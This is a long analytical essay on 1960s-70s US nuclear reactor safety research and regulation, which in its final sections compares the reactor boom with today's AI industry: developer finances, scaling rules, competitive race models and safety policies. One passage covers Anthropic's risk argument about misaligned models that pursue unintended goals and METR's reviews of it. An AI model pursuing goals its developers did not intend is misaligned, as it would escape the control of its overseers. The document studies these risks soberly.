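Spending on all reactor safety research rose from about $24 million in the 1963 fiscal year to an estimated $35 million in 1966. The AEC then cut the part devoted to light-water reactors from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million from 1968 to 1971. The lower figure was about 15 percent of what a utility expected to pay for a 1,000 MW plant ordered in 1967. The vendors also did their own research, but refused to take over more of the government's.

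The war in Vietnam and new social programmes had put pressure on the federal budget. The Bureau of the Budget asked why safety research needed more money when the AEC was already licensing reactors as safe. The AEC replied that construction permits were not licences to operate, and that "many safety issues remain to be resolved". It did not get the increases it wanted, but it protected funding for the breeder reactor, whose safety research received $7 million in the 1970 fiscal year.

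The most important light-water project was LOFT (Loss-of-Fluid Tests), a small test reactor in Idaho in which researchers would deliberately cause a loss-of-coolant accident and observe what happened. In 1963 the AEC hoped to have the reactor ready by 1965. The table shows how the expected date of the experiment changed.

| Date of forecast | Expected date of an accident test with nuclear fuel |
|---|---|
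| January 1964 | Winter of 1968 |
| July 1965 | April 1969 |
| 1967 | May to December 1971 |
| Early 1970 | Late 1974 |

In January 1964 the test was four or five years away. Six years later it was still nearly five years away.

LOFT was delayed partly because of the new understanding of large reactors. The original plan was to let the core melt, but in 1967 the AEC decided it was more important to find out whether emergency cooling worked, and the redesign nearly halted construction for two years. The AEC also blamed poor management by its contractor, Phillips Petroleum, which later handed the main responsibility to another company. The agency insisted on building LOFT to strict quality standards, over the objections of engineers who thought them unnecessary in a reactor meant to suffer an accident. Tight budgets made the delay worse.

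Walker puts much of the blame on the commissioners, who did not treat light-water safety research as urgent. They believed that operating reactors were safe and that careful reviews would keep new ones safe. Before the rush of orders, waiting for LOFT's results had seemed to do little harm. By the time Oyster Creek opened, the AEC had issued permits for dozens of larger plants, and the results were still years away.

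### The tests of late 1970

While they waited for LOFT, the Idaho researchers used a much smaller, electrically heated rig to study parts of an accident. In November and December 1970 they ran four tests of emergency cooling. They heated the model core, let its water escape through a simulated pipe break, and then pumped in emergency coolant.

Steam pressure in the vessel kept the emergency coolant from reaching the core, and about 90 percent of it flowed out through the same break that had drained the original water. In February 1971 the researchers reported "little or no cooling by the emergency coolant".

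The rig's core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a commercial plant. The rig also had only one loop of pipe to carry coolant, while commercial plants had two to four. If a pipe breaks in a plant with four loops, emergency coolant can still reach the core through the other three. With a single loop, the coolant has fewer ways to reach the core and is more likely to escape through the break. The tests therefore did not show that a real plant would lose 90 percent of its emergency coolant.

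The tests did show that engineers' methods for predicting emergency cooling could be badly wrong, since nobody had expected the result. The ACRS had considered a similar problem when it reviewed a Westinghouse design. *The Commercial Demand is Born*, a short history of reactor safety, quotes the committee's warning that much of the emergency water might escape after a break. One scientist who worked on the tests was fairly sure that a real core would flood but admitted that "we can't quantify the margin of safety we have".

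Experiments on fuel at Oak Ridge added to the doubts. If the metal tubes around the fuel swell during an accident, they can block the flow of water between them. Industry tests had found swelling of no more than 60 percent, but Oak Ridge found it could exceed 100 percent. Vendors also claimed that the tubes would survive if they stayed below 2,700 degrees Fahrenheit. In the Oak Ridge experiments, they became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500 degrees, or 35 minutes at 1,950 degrees.

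Other tests from the same years, including tests of core sprays, had turned out as engineers predicted. But Price told the ACRS in March 1971 that his staff was no longer sure it could testify with "reasonable assurance" about emergency cooling at several plants awaiting licences. He asked a group led by Stephen Hanauer, his technical adviser, to report within a month.

Hanauer soon learned that eight of the twelve people working on the supporting tests in Idaho were likely to lose their jobs for lack of money. Researchers had taken the test rig apart to build a better one and could not afford to put it back together. Hanauer asked, "Where else are we in trouble and don't know it?"

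### The 1971 rules

The AEC tried to keep the results to itself while Hanauer's group worked, and did not even tell the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Two of the committee's members heard about the problem on a visit to Idaho, and in late April Seaborg wrote to the committee's chairman that the safety margins might be smaller than predicted. On 26 May the *Washington Post* reported the tests on its front page.

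More than fifty plant applications were under review, some regions were short of electricity, and Congress was about to hold hearings on licensing delays. On 19 June 1971 the AEC issued interim rules without waiting for Hanauer's final report. Each owner had to show by calculation that after a loss-of-coolant accident, the tubes around the fuel would stay below 2,300 degrees and no more than 1 percent of the metal would react with water or steam.

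Because of the Idaho tests, vendors also had to assume in their calculations that any emergency coolant injected while the original water was still rushing out would be lost. The assumed loss was a quarter to a third of the supply, much less than the 90 percent lost in the tests, because the rest would enter after the pressure had fallen. Some plants could meet the rules only by running at lower power. Early estimates of the reduction were 7 or 8 percent at the two Turkey Point reactors in Florida and 2 percent at Indian Point 2.

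Vendors did not consider the rules unreasonable, and the ACRS accepted them as a temporary measure. Some of the AEC's own experts were less satisfied. Several members of Hanauer's group distrusted the computer programs that vendors would use for the calculations. The Oak Ridge researchers doubted that a limit of 2,300 degrees would always keep the tubes from becoming brittle, because their tests had shown that time at high temperature mattered too.

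In July the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded in 1969 to oppose the misuse of technology in war, published a report calling emergency cooling systems "likely to fail" and asked the AEC to stop issuing operating licences. Walker notes that the report contained no new technical information. It also gave the public little sense of how much the rig differed from a reactor, or how much emergency cooling had improved since 1966. He concludes that the technical problems could be solved with time and money, but that the AEC damaged its own credibility by hiding the results and then hurrying to reassure people.

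The rules did not satisfy the AEC's licensing boards either. In December 1971 the board considering an operating licence for Indian Point 2 said it did not have enough information about emergency cooling to grant one. Five years earlier the ACRS had expected the builders to settle such questions during construction.

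## Whether competition between vendors caused the safety gap

In January 1972, a month after the licensing board at Indian Point 2 asked for more information, the AEC opened public hearings on emergency cooling for every light-water reactor. The simplest explanation for so many unanswered questions is that General Electric and Westinghouse had raced to sell large plants before anyone could answer them. But the vendors' rivalry caused a safety problem only if those questions proved dangerous and if rivalry, rather than something else, kept them unanswered.

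### The emergency cooling hearings

The AEC wanted to settle in one proceeding the issues that opponents were raising plant by plant. The hearings took 135 days over a year and a half and filled more than 22,000 pages of transcript, according to Walker and Wellock. All four vendors took part, along with several utilities, three states and an alliance of sixty citizens' groups (Benson, *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, 2022). The testimony revealed that the AEC's own experts disagreed about the interim rules of 1971. Opponents accused the agency of intimidating staff who had doubts.

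The final rule, published in January 1974, lowered the maximum allowed temperature of the tubes around the fuel from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. It also limited how much of the tube wall could oxidise. The Oak Ridge researchers had pointed out that oxidation depends on time as well as temperature. The AEC applied the rule to reactors it had already licensed, which it seldom did with major new requirements.

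Owners now knew what they had to calculate, but nobody could yet check the calculations against a real accident because the LOFT test reactor was unfinished.

### What the LOFT tests found

LOFT's first accident test with nuclear fuel took place on 9 December 1978, ten years later than the AEC had forecast in January 1964. Oyster Creek had been running for nine years by then.

The LOFT reactor produced up to 50 MW of heat, about a sixtieth as much as a plant that generates 1,000 MW of electricity. The researchers simulated a complete break in one of the pipes carrying water into the reactor and reduced the emergency water supply to represent failed pumps. *Analysis of LOFT Loss-of-Coolant Experiments L2-2, L2-3, and L3-0* (Leach and Linebarger, 1979) reports that the hottest fuel tube reached about 960 degrees Fahrenheit in the first test and about 1,190 degrees in a second test, run at higher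 power in May 1979. Both temperatures were far below the legal limit of 2,200 degrees.

The tubes stopped heating up within six seconds and were wet again after about eight, before the emergency pumps had delivered any water. The reactor's original water had cooled them. As hot water reached the break and turned to steam, less water escaped, and the main pumps, which were still running, pushed more of it through the core.

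The computer program used for the forecast had missed this effect. The researchers adjusted the program until it reproduced the first test, but the adjusted version failed to predict the same effect in the second. The errors were at least on the safe side, since the program predicted higher temperatures than the fuel actually reached.

In a June 1982 test, the main pumps were switched off within a second of the break, so they could not help cool the core, and the emergency water was also delayed. According to NRC records, the temperature peaked at about 1,480 degrees and there was no sign of damage to the core. Modro, Aksan and colleagues (1989) reviewed the whole series in *Review of LOFT Large Break Experiments* and concluded that the fuel heated up much less than experts had expected and that emergency cooling worked even with some equipment out of action. Only a small part of the emergency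 water escaped without reaching the core, compared with about 90 percent in the small rig of 1970.

The tests showed that the vendors had been right in 1968 to say that pressurized-water reactors had a good margin of safety against a large pipe break, although they could not have demonstrated it then. The tests provided much less evidence about General Electric's boiling-water reactors. The tests were also based on the assumption that some emergency equipment would start and that the operators would leave it running.

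### Browns Ferry and Three Mile Island

In March 1975 a technician at Browns Ferry, the TVA plant whose order had surprised the industry in 1966, was using a candle to look for air leaks when the flame ignited the insulation around electrical cables. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled the safety equipment of one of the two reactors it affected. Designers had given each reactor several safety systems so that one could fail without the others, but a single fire could damage the cables of more than one system. The plant's unprecedented size had little to do with this weakness, which a small plant could also have had.

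That October the NRC, which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work, published a study of accident risks. The study, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concluded that reactors posed a very small risk compared with fires, dam failures and air crashes. Some experts objected that it had overlooked many of the ways a major accident could happen. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the study's summary.

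Two months later, on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the second Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania, and cooling water poured out. The emergency cooling system started as designed, but the operators' instruments misled them into thinking there was too much water, so they cut the system's flow to a trickle. About half of the core melted.

The containment held, and fewer than 20 of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine-131 in the reactor escaped. About 144,000 people left the area. Walker and Wellock report that careful studies over two decades found no increase in cancer that researchers could attribute to the accident.

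Three Mile Island showed that a large reactor could melt down even with working emergency cooling, and that a melted core would not always break the containment. The accident began in a way few people had studied. For more than a decade, the AEC, its critics and the vendors had argued mostly about the sudden break of a very large pipe.

LOFT's managers moved quickly to testing smaller leaks. On 31 May 1979, in a test without nuclear heat, they let water escape from the top of the pressurizer, the tank that controls the pressure in the cooling system. The gauge showed more water than the tank held. Leach and Linebarger concluded that small leaks needed more work before anyone could predict them as accurately as large ones. If LOFT had opened on time, researchers might have reached this problem before 1979, but small leaks had not been a priority.

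The Three Mile Island accident is hard to trace to the price war of the 1960s. Babcock and Wilcox, which supplied the reactor, had never sold a turnkey plant, and the immediate faults were in a valve, the instruments and the operators' response.

### General Electric's small containment

General Electric's Mark I containment provides the best evidence that an open question was dangerous. A steel shell shaped like a light bulb surrounds the reactor, and large pipes connect the shell to a ring-shaped tank half full of water. If a reactor pipe breaks, steam rushes into the water and condenses, which limits the pressure. The shell can therefore be much smaller and cheaper than the containment of a typical pressurized-water reactor. All of General Electric's American turnkey plants had a Mark I containment, and so did Browns Ferry.

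The disadvantage of a small containment is that it has less room for gases that do not condense, so the same amount of hydrogen from overheated fuel tubes raises the pressure much more than it would in a large one.

In September 1972 Stephen Hanauer, who had led the AEC's review of emergency cooling, suggested that the agency discourage new pressure-suppression containments because he thought their safety disadvantages outweighed the savings. Joseph Hendrie, a senior licensing official who later chaired the NRC, replied within days that the idea was attractive, but that the industry and regulators had accepted the design so widely that discouraging it now might mean the end of nuclear power. The AEC kept licensing the design.

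On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and cut off power to its cooling systems. Three reactors with Mark I containments melted down, and all three containments leaked. Hydrogen explosions wrecked several of the buildings around them. More than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. A larger containment would probably have given the operators more time, though it might also have failed after days without cooling.

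Fukushima Daiichi 1 was a turnkey plant that the Tokyo Electric Power Company bought from General Electric in 1966. The 460 MW reactor opened in 1971. But the turnkey contract does not explain the accident. Toshiba supplied the third reactor, which also melted down, and Tokyo Electric and Japanese regulators had prepared for a much smaller tsunami.

The idea of a small containment came before the turnkey price war. General Electric had used water to condense the steam at Humboldt Bay, a small California plant that opened in 1963. But competition gave the company a reason to keep a cheaper design as its reactors grew. Westinghouse later offered a smaller containment of its own, which used ice to condense the steam.

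### Why the questions stayed open

Reactor companies and their customers complained about the cost of safety, but even a company with no competitors would want cheaper and faster approvals. The vendors told the AEC in 1968 that their plants needed no major new research, and General Electric had asked for looser rules on other equipment in return for better emergency cooling. One utility executive called licensing "a modern day Spanish Inquisition" run by people with "no serious economic discipline".

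Competition added another problem, because a vendor that voluntarily improved its plant would have to charge more than one that did not. For emergency cooling, the extra charge could have been small. The trade press estimated that the AEC's 1971 review would add $4 million to the cost of a typical reactor. For an 800 MW plant, that is $5 per kilowatt, about a tenth of General Electric's cut to the going price at Oyster Creek. Designing a plant to survive a meltdown would probably have cost much more.

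A regulator can remove this disadvantage by requiring the same improvement from every vendor. When the ACRS insisted on better emergency cooling in 1966, both leading vendors provided it. It is harder to explain why the AEC did not ask for more.

The AEC was responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power. Its reluctance to regulate was not caused by the price war between General Electric and Westinghouse, which came later. In 1955 Commissioner Willard Libby worried that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". The following year the AEC approved construction of the Fermi reactor in Michigan despite the reservations of its own safety committee. Officials were more worried about competition with other countries than between vendors. Commissioner Thomas Murray had warned in 1953 of a "nuclear power race" with the Soviet Union.

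Walker lists ten roles that the AEC played, among them promoter, publicist, inspector and enforcer. The boom made these roles harder to combine. Between 1965 and 1970 the regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent while its caseload grew by about 600 percent, so each employee handled nearly five times as many cases. Walker and Wellock write that after the failed cooling tests of 1970, the AEC wanted to avoid a public debate "that could slow the bandwagon market".

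Competition between vendors contributed to the safety gap indirectly. Their low prices helped start the rush of orders, which overloaded the regulators and made any admission of doubt more damaging.

Nuclear power competed with coal, so even a single reactor vendor would have faced competitive pressure. The clearest example concerns the warm water that power stations return to rivers and lakes, where it can harm fish. Nuclear plants released more waste heat than coal plants because they used steam less efficiently. In the late 1960s members of Congress proposed giving the AEC power to regulate this heat. The agency feared that this would put nuclear power at a disadvantage, and it opposed the bills unless coal plants had to meet the same conditions. Congress eventually passed a law that covered most fossil-fuel plants as well.

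The AEC moved money from light-water safety research to the breeder reactor over the objections of the ACRS and its own regulatory staff. Seaborg called the breeder "a priority national goal" because it promised almost unlimited fuel. When the cooling tests failed, he was seeking President Nixon's support for the breeder, and a public argument about reactor safety could have lost him votes in Congress. The AEC's commitment to the breeder explains the slow progress of LOFT better than the vendors' rivalry does, although the vendors could have paid for more research themselves.

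In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped the industry's liability for an accident at $560 million, with $60 million coming from private insurance and the rest from the government. *Advanced Technology and Public Policy* (deLeon 1979) describes the law as removing an obstacle to reactor orders. An AEC study published in 1957 estimated property damage of $7 billion from the worst accident it considered, so the limit would have covered 8 percent of that damage. Congress renewed the act in 1965, before the rush of orders.

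The Price-Anderson Act reduced what both vendors and plant owners stood to lose from a disaster, and would have done so whether there was one vendor or four. Owners still had a strong reason to avoid accidents, because the act capped claims by the public but did not cover the loss of the plant. At Three Mile Island, the owners lost a reactor that had been in commercial service for only three months.

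Events after the summer of 1971 suggest that the AEC's attitude mattered more than the number of vendors. James Schlesinger, who replaced Seaborg as chairman, told the industry that October not to expect the AEC to fight its "political, social, and commercial battles". The agency accepted the Calvert Cliffs ruling on environmental reviews, held the cooling hearings and tightened its rules, even though the same four vendors were still competing and orders reached 38 in 1972. In 1974 Congress split the AEC and gave its regulatory work to the NRC.

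But the AEC changed partly under pressure, because a court had ruled against it and public trust was falling. Hanauer's suggestion about containments also failed under the new chairman, when many plants already used the design.

### Programmes with less commercial rivalry

Britain is a useful comparison because a state-owned utility, the Central Electricity Generating Board, bought nearly all of the country's reactors. In 1965 the board chose a gas-cooled design over American water-cooled types for its new Dungeness B station. The Minister of Power told Parliament that Britain had "hit the jackpot" with "the greatest break-through of all time" (Hansard, 1965). He expected the electricity to cost about 10 percent less than electricity from the American designs.

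The only existing reactor of this type was a 33 MW prototype. Each of the two at Dungeness B was to produce 615 MW, nearly 19 times as much. The builder, Atomic Power Constructions, had only an outline design when it won the job (Wearne, 2015, *Evolution of UK Contract Structure for Nuclear Power New Build*). Serious problems with the pressure vessels, boilers and gas circulation appeared after about a year, when the reactor buildings were already partly built. The company stopped trading in 1969. The station was due in 1970 but began commercial operation in 1983, and its cost rose from £89 million to £685 million, before adjusting for inflation.

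Dungeness B shows that public ownership of the buyer does not prevent reckless scaling up. But it is a poor test of what happens without competition, because private groups of companies bid against each other for turnkey contracts, at prices that were fixed except for inflation and some design changes. Wearne thinks the winner was more used to competing on price than on engineering. The government's Atomic Energy Authority, which had developed the gas-cooled reactor, also helped to judge the bids. Britain had created a separate safety inspectorate in 1959, so the Authority, unlike the AEC, no longer regulated safety. The project failed mainly on engineering and cost, and it caused no serious accident.

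The same utility did much better with Sizewell B, which it began building in 1987. It chose an American design that was already running elsewhere, spent six years preparing and completed much of the engineering before construction. The station finished close to schedule and about 20 percent over budget.

Canada had even less competition. A government company designed its reactors, a public utility in Ontario bought them, and both helped to pay for the first one. In 1959 they announced a full-scale plant at Douglas Point while their 22 MW demonstration reactor was still under construction. In 1964, before Douglas Point had started up, the utility ordered two 500 MW units, each about 23 times the size of the demonstration reactor. Canadian planners were therefore willing to order larger reactors before the previous ones had run, even without a price war. Unlike Dungeness B, these reactors became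 the basis of a successful national programme.

The Soviet Union had no private vendors. Its officials told outsiders that operating costs were irrelevant while they were demonstrating reactors, and they then planned a series of 1,000 MW units. deLeon reports that they apparently chose a water-cooled, graphite-moderated type partly because it was supposed to be safer to operate. In 1986 a reactor of this type exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. It had no containment comparable to those around American reactors.

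These programmes differed from the American one in too many ways for a comparison to measure how much competition added to the risk. They do show that governments could also build large reactors too soon and choose dangerous designs even when no companies were competing on price.

### Whether tougher review made plants safer

In the 1970s, courts, citizens' groups and state politicians broke up the close relationship between utilities, the AEC and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Benson calls this relationship the "uranium triangle" and asks whether the tougher scrutiny that followed made reactors safer.

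The study covers 115 reactors from 1984 to 2020. It counts the reports that owners must send to the NRC when, for example, a safety system fails or a reactor shuts down unexpectedly. It starts in 1984 because the NRC set the same reporting rules for every plant that year. Benson compares reactors at the same point in time and allows for differences in age, size, ownership, builders' experience and state politics.

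Reactors that waited 1 percent longer for an operating licence filed about 0.4 percent fewer reports. Licences granted before the Calvert Cliffs ruling took an average of 21 months, and those applied for afterwards took 82. A wait 3.9 times as long is associated with about 42 percent fewer reports (3.9 to the power of −0.4 is 0.58).

Benson does not claim that longer reviews caused the improvement, and most of the reports concern minor events. The study also found no relationship between safety and the time the government took to issue a construction permit, the stage at which the AEC had approved the large designs of the 1960s. One possible reason is that the most important design changes, including those to emergency cooling, applied to every reactor, so a comparison between reactors could not detect their benefit.

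The study's evidence on competition itself is mixed. There were about one-sixth fewer reports from reactors that regulated utilities had transferred to companies selling electricity in competitive markets. Benson again warns against reading this as cause and effect, but suggests that the new owners had more to gain from running their plants well. An unplanned shutdown costs such an owner money the same day. But if a vendor sold a reactor with a weak containment in 1966, decades might pass before an accident exposed the weakness, and the liability cap would limit what the vendor owed the public.

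## The case that AI companies are repeating the pattern

Writers who look to nuclear history for lessons about AI usually choose weapons and arms control, but a few have looked at nuclear power. In a 2024 paper, Cristian Trout uses the nuclear industry's liability system as a model, arguing that developers of the most advanced AI should have to insure against catastrophic losses, with a cap on their liability. AI companies want another five to fifty gigawatts of nuclear power by 2028, and the AI Now Institute argues in *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) that their demands are undermining nuclear regulation.

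The comparison between the turnkey years and AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google is an inference from the records of the two industries. These developers train large AI models and sell access to them. Training and running the models takes huge numbers of specialised chips in data centres, a resource the industry calls compute.

### Prices and costs

In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was losing money on its $200-a-month subscription because people used it more than expected. A flat subscription has the same weakness as a turnkey contract, since in both the seller sets the price before knowing how much the work will cost.

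Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gave better figures in the prospectus it filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports the company's revenue and operating losses for the first six months of 2025 and 2026. The last row of the table is calculated from the other two.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
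|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.2 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Operating loss | $2.1 billion | $0.7 billion |
| Share of operating costs that revenue covered | 36% | 96% |

The AEC later estimated that Jersey Central paid 54 percent of what Oyster Creek cost to build. Anthropic's customers covered less than that share of its costs in 2025, but nearly all of them a year later. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's costs include research on future models. The company also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares, so that part isn't evidence of low prices.

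Anthropic does not appear to sell its product below the cost of providing it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the half-year cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion and that of research computing and infrastructure at $9.7 billion. Figures from the data firm Sacra imply that all compute and infrastructure cost only about $8.9 billion, so the split is uncertain. But even if Anthropic had spent all $8.9 billion on serving customers, its revenue would have been nearly twice that amount.

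A defender of the comparison could reply that research is a cost of staying in business, because a developer must keep building new models to keep its customers. By that measure, Anthropic's prices did not quite cover its costs in early 2026. But the gap was far smaller than General Electric's, and it disappears if stock-based pay and non-cash charitable gifts are excluded.

A price war could still change this. Anthropic's prospectus warns that the company might have to cut the price of tokens, the short pieces of text it charges for. Westinghouse did much worse after General Electric undercut it. Anthropic's margin has already narrowed once. Sacra reports that the ratio of its revenue to its compute and infrastructure costs fell from 2.08 in the second quarter to 1.72 in the third, mainly because the company bought $5 billion of expensive short-term compute.

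### Spending ahead of demand

The resemblance is closer in spending. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future leases, buildings, energy and equipment, according to *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alphabet alone had committed more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. Some of the leases run for 30 years. Not all of the money is for data centres, and the companies report their commitments in different ways. But the build-out has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more cash than their businesses bring in. The research firm Gartner has warned that much of the investment may never pay off.

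Anthropic has committed to buy at least $475 billion of computing from cloud companies, and must pay for much of it even if it doesn't need it. Leases on chips could bring the total to $750 billion. Most of its customers have made no similar commitment, and many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. The $475 billion is about 44 times the roughly $10.8 billion of future services that customers had contracted for in June 2026.

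In this respect Anthropic looks more like a utility of the late 1960s than like General Electric. Utilities committed to large plants because they expected demand to keep growing. When growth slowed in the 1970s, they abandoned reactors on which they had already spent billions. Anthropic told investors that it must expand revenue rapidly to meet its commitments, but that it expects its growth rate to decline.

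Anthropic does have large reserves. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows the industry, calculates that the company has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion. That would cover a little over a quarter of the $475 billion.

The companies' forecasts also depend on one another, much as Bupp and Derian described in the reactor market. A cloud company can cite its contracts with Anthropic as proof that its new data centres will find customers, while Anthropic can cite them as proof that it will have the capacity to grow. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through online marketplaces that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run. If businesses bought less AI than expected, all these forecasts would fail together, so their agreement is weak evidence that any of them is right. Anthropic's $475 billion should not be added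 to the $3 trillion, because the cloud companies are building partly to supply Anthropic.

### Extrapolating to larger systems

Reactor vendors used a scaling rule to predict the cost of plants they had never built. AI developers have rules of their own. The best known comes from a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, who trained language models of many sizes and measured how badly each predicted the next piece of text:

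prediction error ∝ (compute used in training)^−0.05

With this exponent, ten times as much compute reduces the error by about 11 percent. The evidence for the rule was much better than anything General Electric had in 1963. Some of the trends held while the quantity measured grew more than ten-million-fold, whereas the reactor vendors had only a few small plants to work from.

But the rule predicts average error, while customers and regulators care about what a model can do and how it behaves. The vendors' rule had a similar gap. It covered the cost of a large plant but not how often the plant would break down or whether its containment would survive a meltdown. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the possibility that a model's abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its safety argument.

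Anthropic's business plan relies on another extrapolation. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, the plan centers on AI that improves itself, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals without such AI. General Electric also bet on a product that did not yet exist, a large reactor that would become cheap with practice.

### Buyers who follow other buyers

Some companies describe their spending on AI in terms that recall Sporn's bandwagon market. In early 2025, IBM surveyed 2,000 chief executives, and 64 percent said the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood what value those technologies would bring. The executives surveyed reported that only a quarter of their AI projects had delivered the expected return.

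IBM sells AI services, and its survey question covered technology in general. The survey also came before most of the growth in Anthropic's sales. A 13-fold increase in revenue could mean that buyers are copying one another or that the product has become much more useful, and the total alone doesn't show which. Utilities had to wait years to find out what their reactors cost. A business that pays for AI by use can see its bill every month, so if many customers are still buying without evidence that AI is worth the money, they will probably stop sooner than the utilities did.

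### Testing time and rivals' safeguards

The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check a new model, o3, for dangers. Testers had six months to check GPT-4, which was released in 2023. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster. The article describes one company at one time, and OpenAI has since held back a model that fell short in the company's own safety tests.

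The reactor boom mostly slowed reviews, as applications piled up at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The closer parallel to AI is the interim rules on emergency cooling, which the AEC issued in 1971 before its own experts had finished their report.

AI companies mostly write their own safety policies, and some of these mention competitors. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards it requires before it releases a dangerous model. The company said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised that it would first confirm that the risks had changed and publicly announce the adjustment. It also said the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and that its safeguards would remain stronger than the other developer's.

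Anthropic's policy had a similar clause in 2025. If a competitor reached a dangerous level of capability without adequate protection, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, on the grounds that this would add little to the total risk. It said it would then press the US government to regulate. Anthropic has since revised the policy, but the prospectus contains a related position. Mowshowitz reads it as saying that the company will admit outside evaluators whether or not its competitors do, but will not slow development unless the whole industry does.

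These clauses rest on a reasonable concern that if a careful company stops and a careless one continues, the public may be no safer. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them. Reactor vendors faced a similar problem, which the ACRS addressed in 1966 by asking the two leading vendors for better emergency cooling.

### METR's reviews

Anthropic's *Risk Report* covers three dangers: misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend; AI that automates AI research; and chemical and biological weapons. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a guide to the 186-page report, notes that Anthropic's argument about misalignment is more formal than its arguments about the other two.

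That argument is a chain of claims whose probabilities are given in words. Based partly on experience with earlier models, Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe and pervasive misalignment that it has failed to detect. If they did, Anthropic thinks its other protections would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. In 1967, the AEC's task force similarly trusted emergency cooling to prevent a meltdown but did not trust the containment to hold if one happened.

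METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined Anthropic's argument at the company's invitation. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low as of July 2026, but attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

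The two records are most alike in how safety can depend on small size or limited capability. Small reactors were safe partly because of their size, but vendors were building reactors too large for that protection years before anyone had tested the emergency cooling meant to replace it. If today's AI models are safe mainly because they cannot yet do enough damage, that protection will also shrink as they improve, and developers would need to have a better safeguard ready by then.

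For METR's review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither, whereas the AEC's commissioners held back the ACRS's 1966 letter on core melting.

A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on much more of the company's private data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but it thought Anthropic's mid-July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research.

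### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to show why even a developer that fears a disaster might cut back on safety. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

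A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. The paper calls *e* enmity, and it measures how much the team minds losing. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, and a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, its rival can win by choosing a level just below 0.3. With *e* = 1, the rival gains nothing by losing, so it prefers a 30 percent chance of winning safely. The leader must therefore be less careful. The highest safety level at which the rival has no reason to undercut it is:

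leader's safety level = lead ÷ *e*

This gives 0.2, or an 80 percent chance of disaster. If *e* is 0.4, the leader can choose 0.5, because the rival would score 0.3 either by undercutting it or by letting it win (0.5 × 0.6). If *e* is 0.2 or less, the leader can take every precaution. A close race between teams that both care a great deal about winning is enough to make the danger high, even if neither team is reckless.

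The chance of disaster also depends on what the teams know. Let *n* be the number of teams, and suppose each team's capability is random, with every value from 0 to a maximum, *m*, equally likely. If no team knows any capability, even its own, each chooses a safety level of *m* ÷ (*e* × *n*). If each knows only its own capability, a team with capability *c* chooses a safety level of *c* ÷ (1 + *e* × (*n* − 1)). In both cases, a result above 1 means full safety. The table gives the average chance of disaster calculated from these formulas when *m* is 2.

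| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0% | 36% | 39% |
| 4 | 1 | 50% | 60% | 61% |

More teams, more enmity and more information all raise the danger here, as Armstrong and colleagues conclude. A team that knows it is behind is tempted to catch up by taking risks, and a leader that knows its lead is small could lose it by being careful. But with other parameter values, more information lowers the danger. If *m* is 1, so that skill matters less compared with risk-taking, two teams with *e* = 0.5 face a 56 percent chance of disaster when each knows only its own capability and 42 percent when each also knows the other's.

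### How well the model fits the reactor vendors

Conditions in the reactor market match the model fairly well. General Electric and Westinghouse cared who won, and each could see the other's prices. A cautious vendor could also lose sales, because a larger containment made a plant more expensive.

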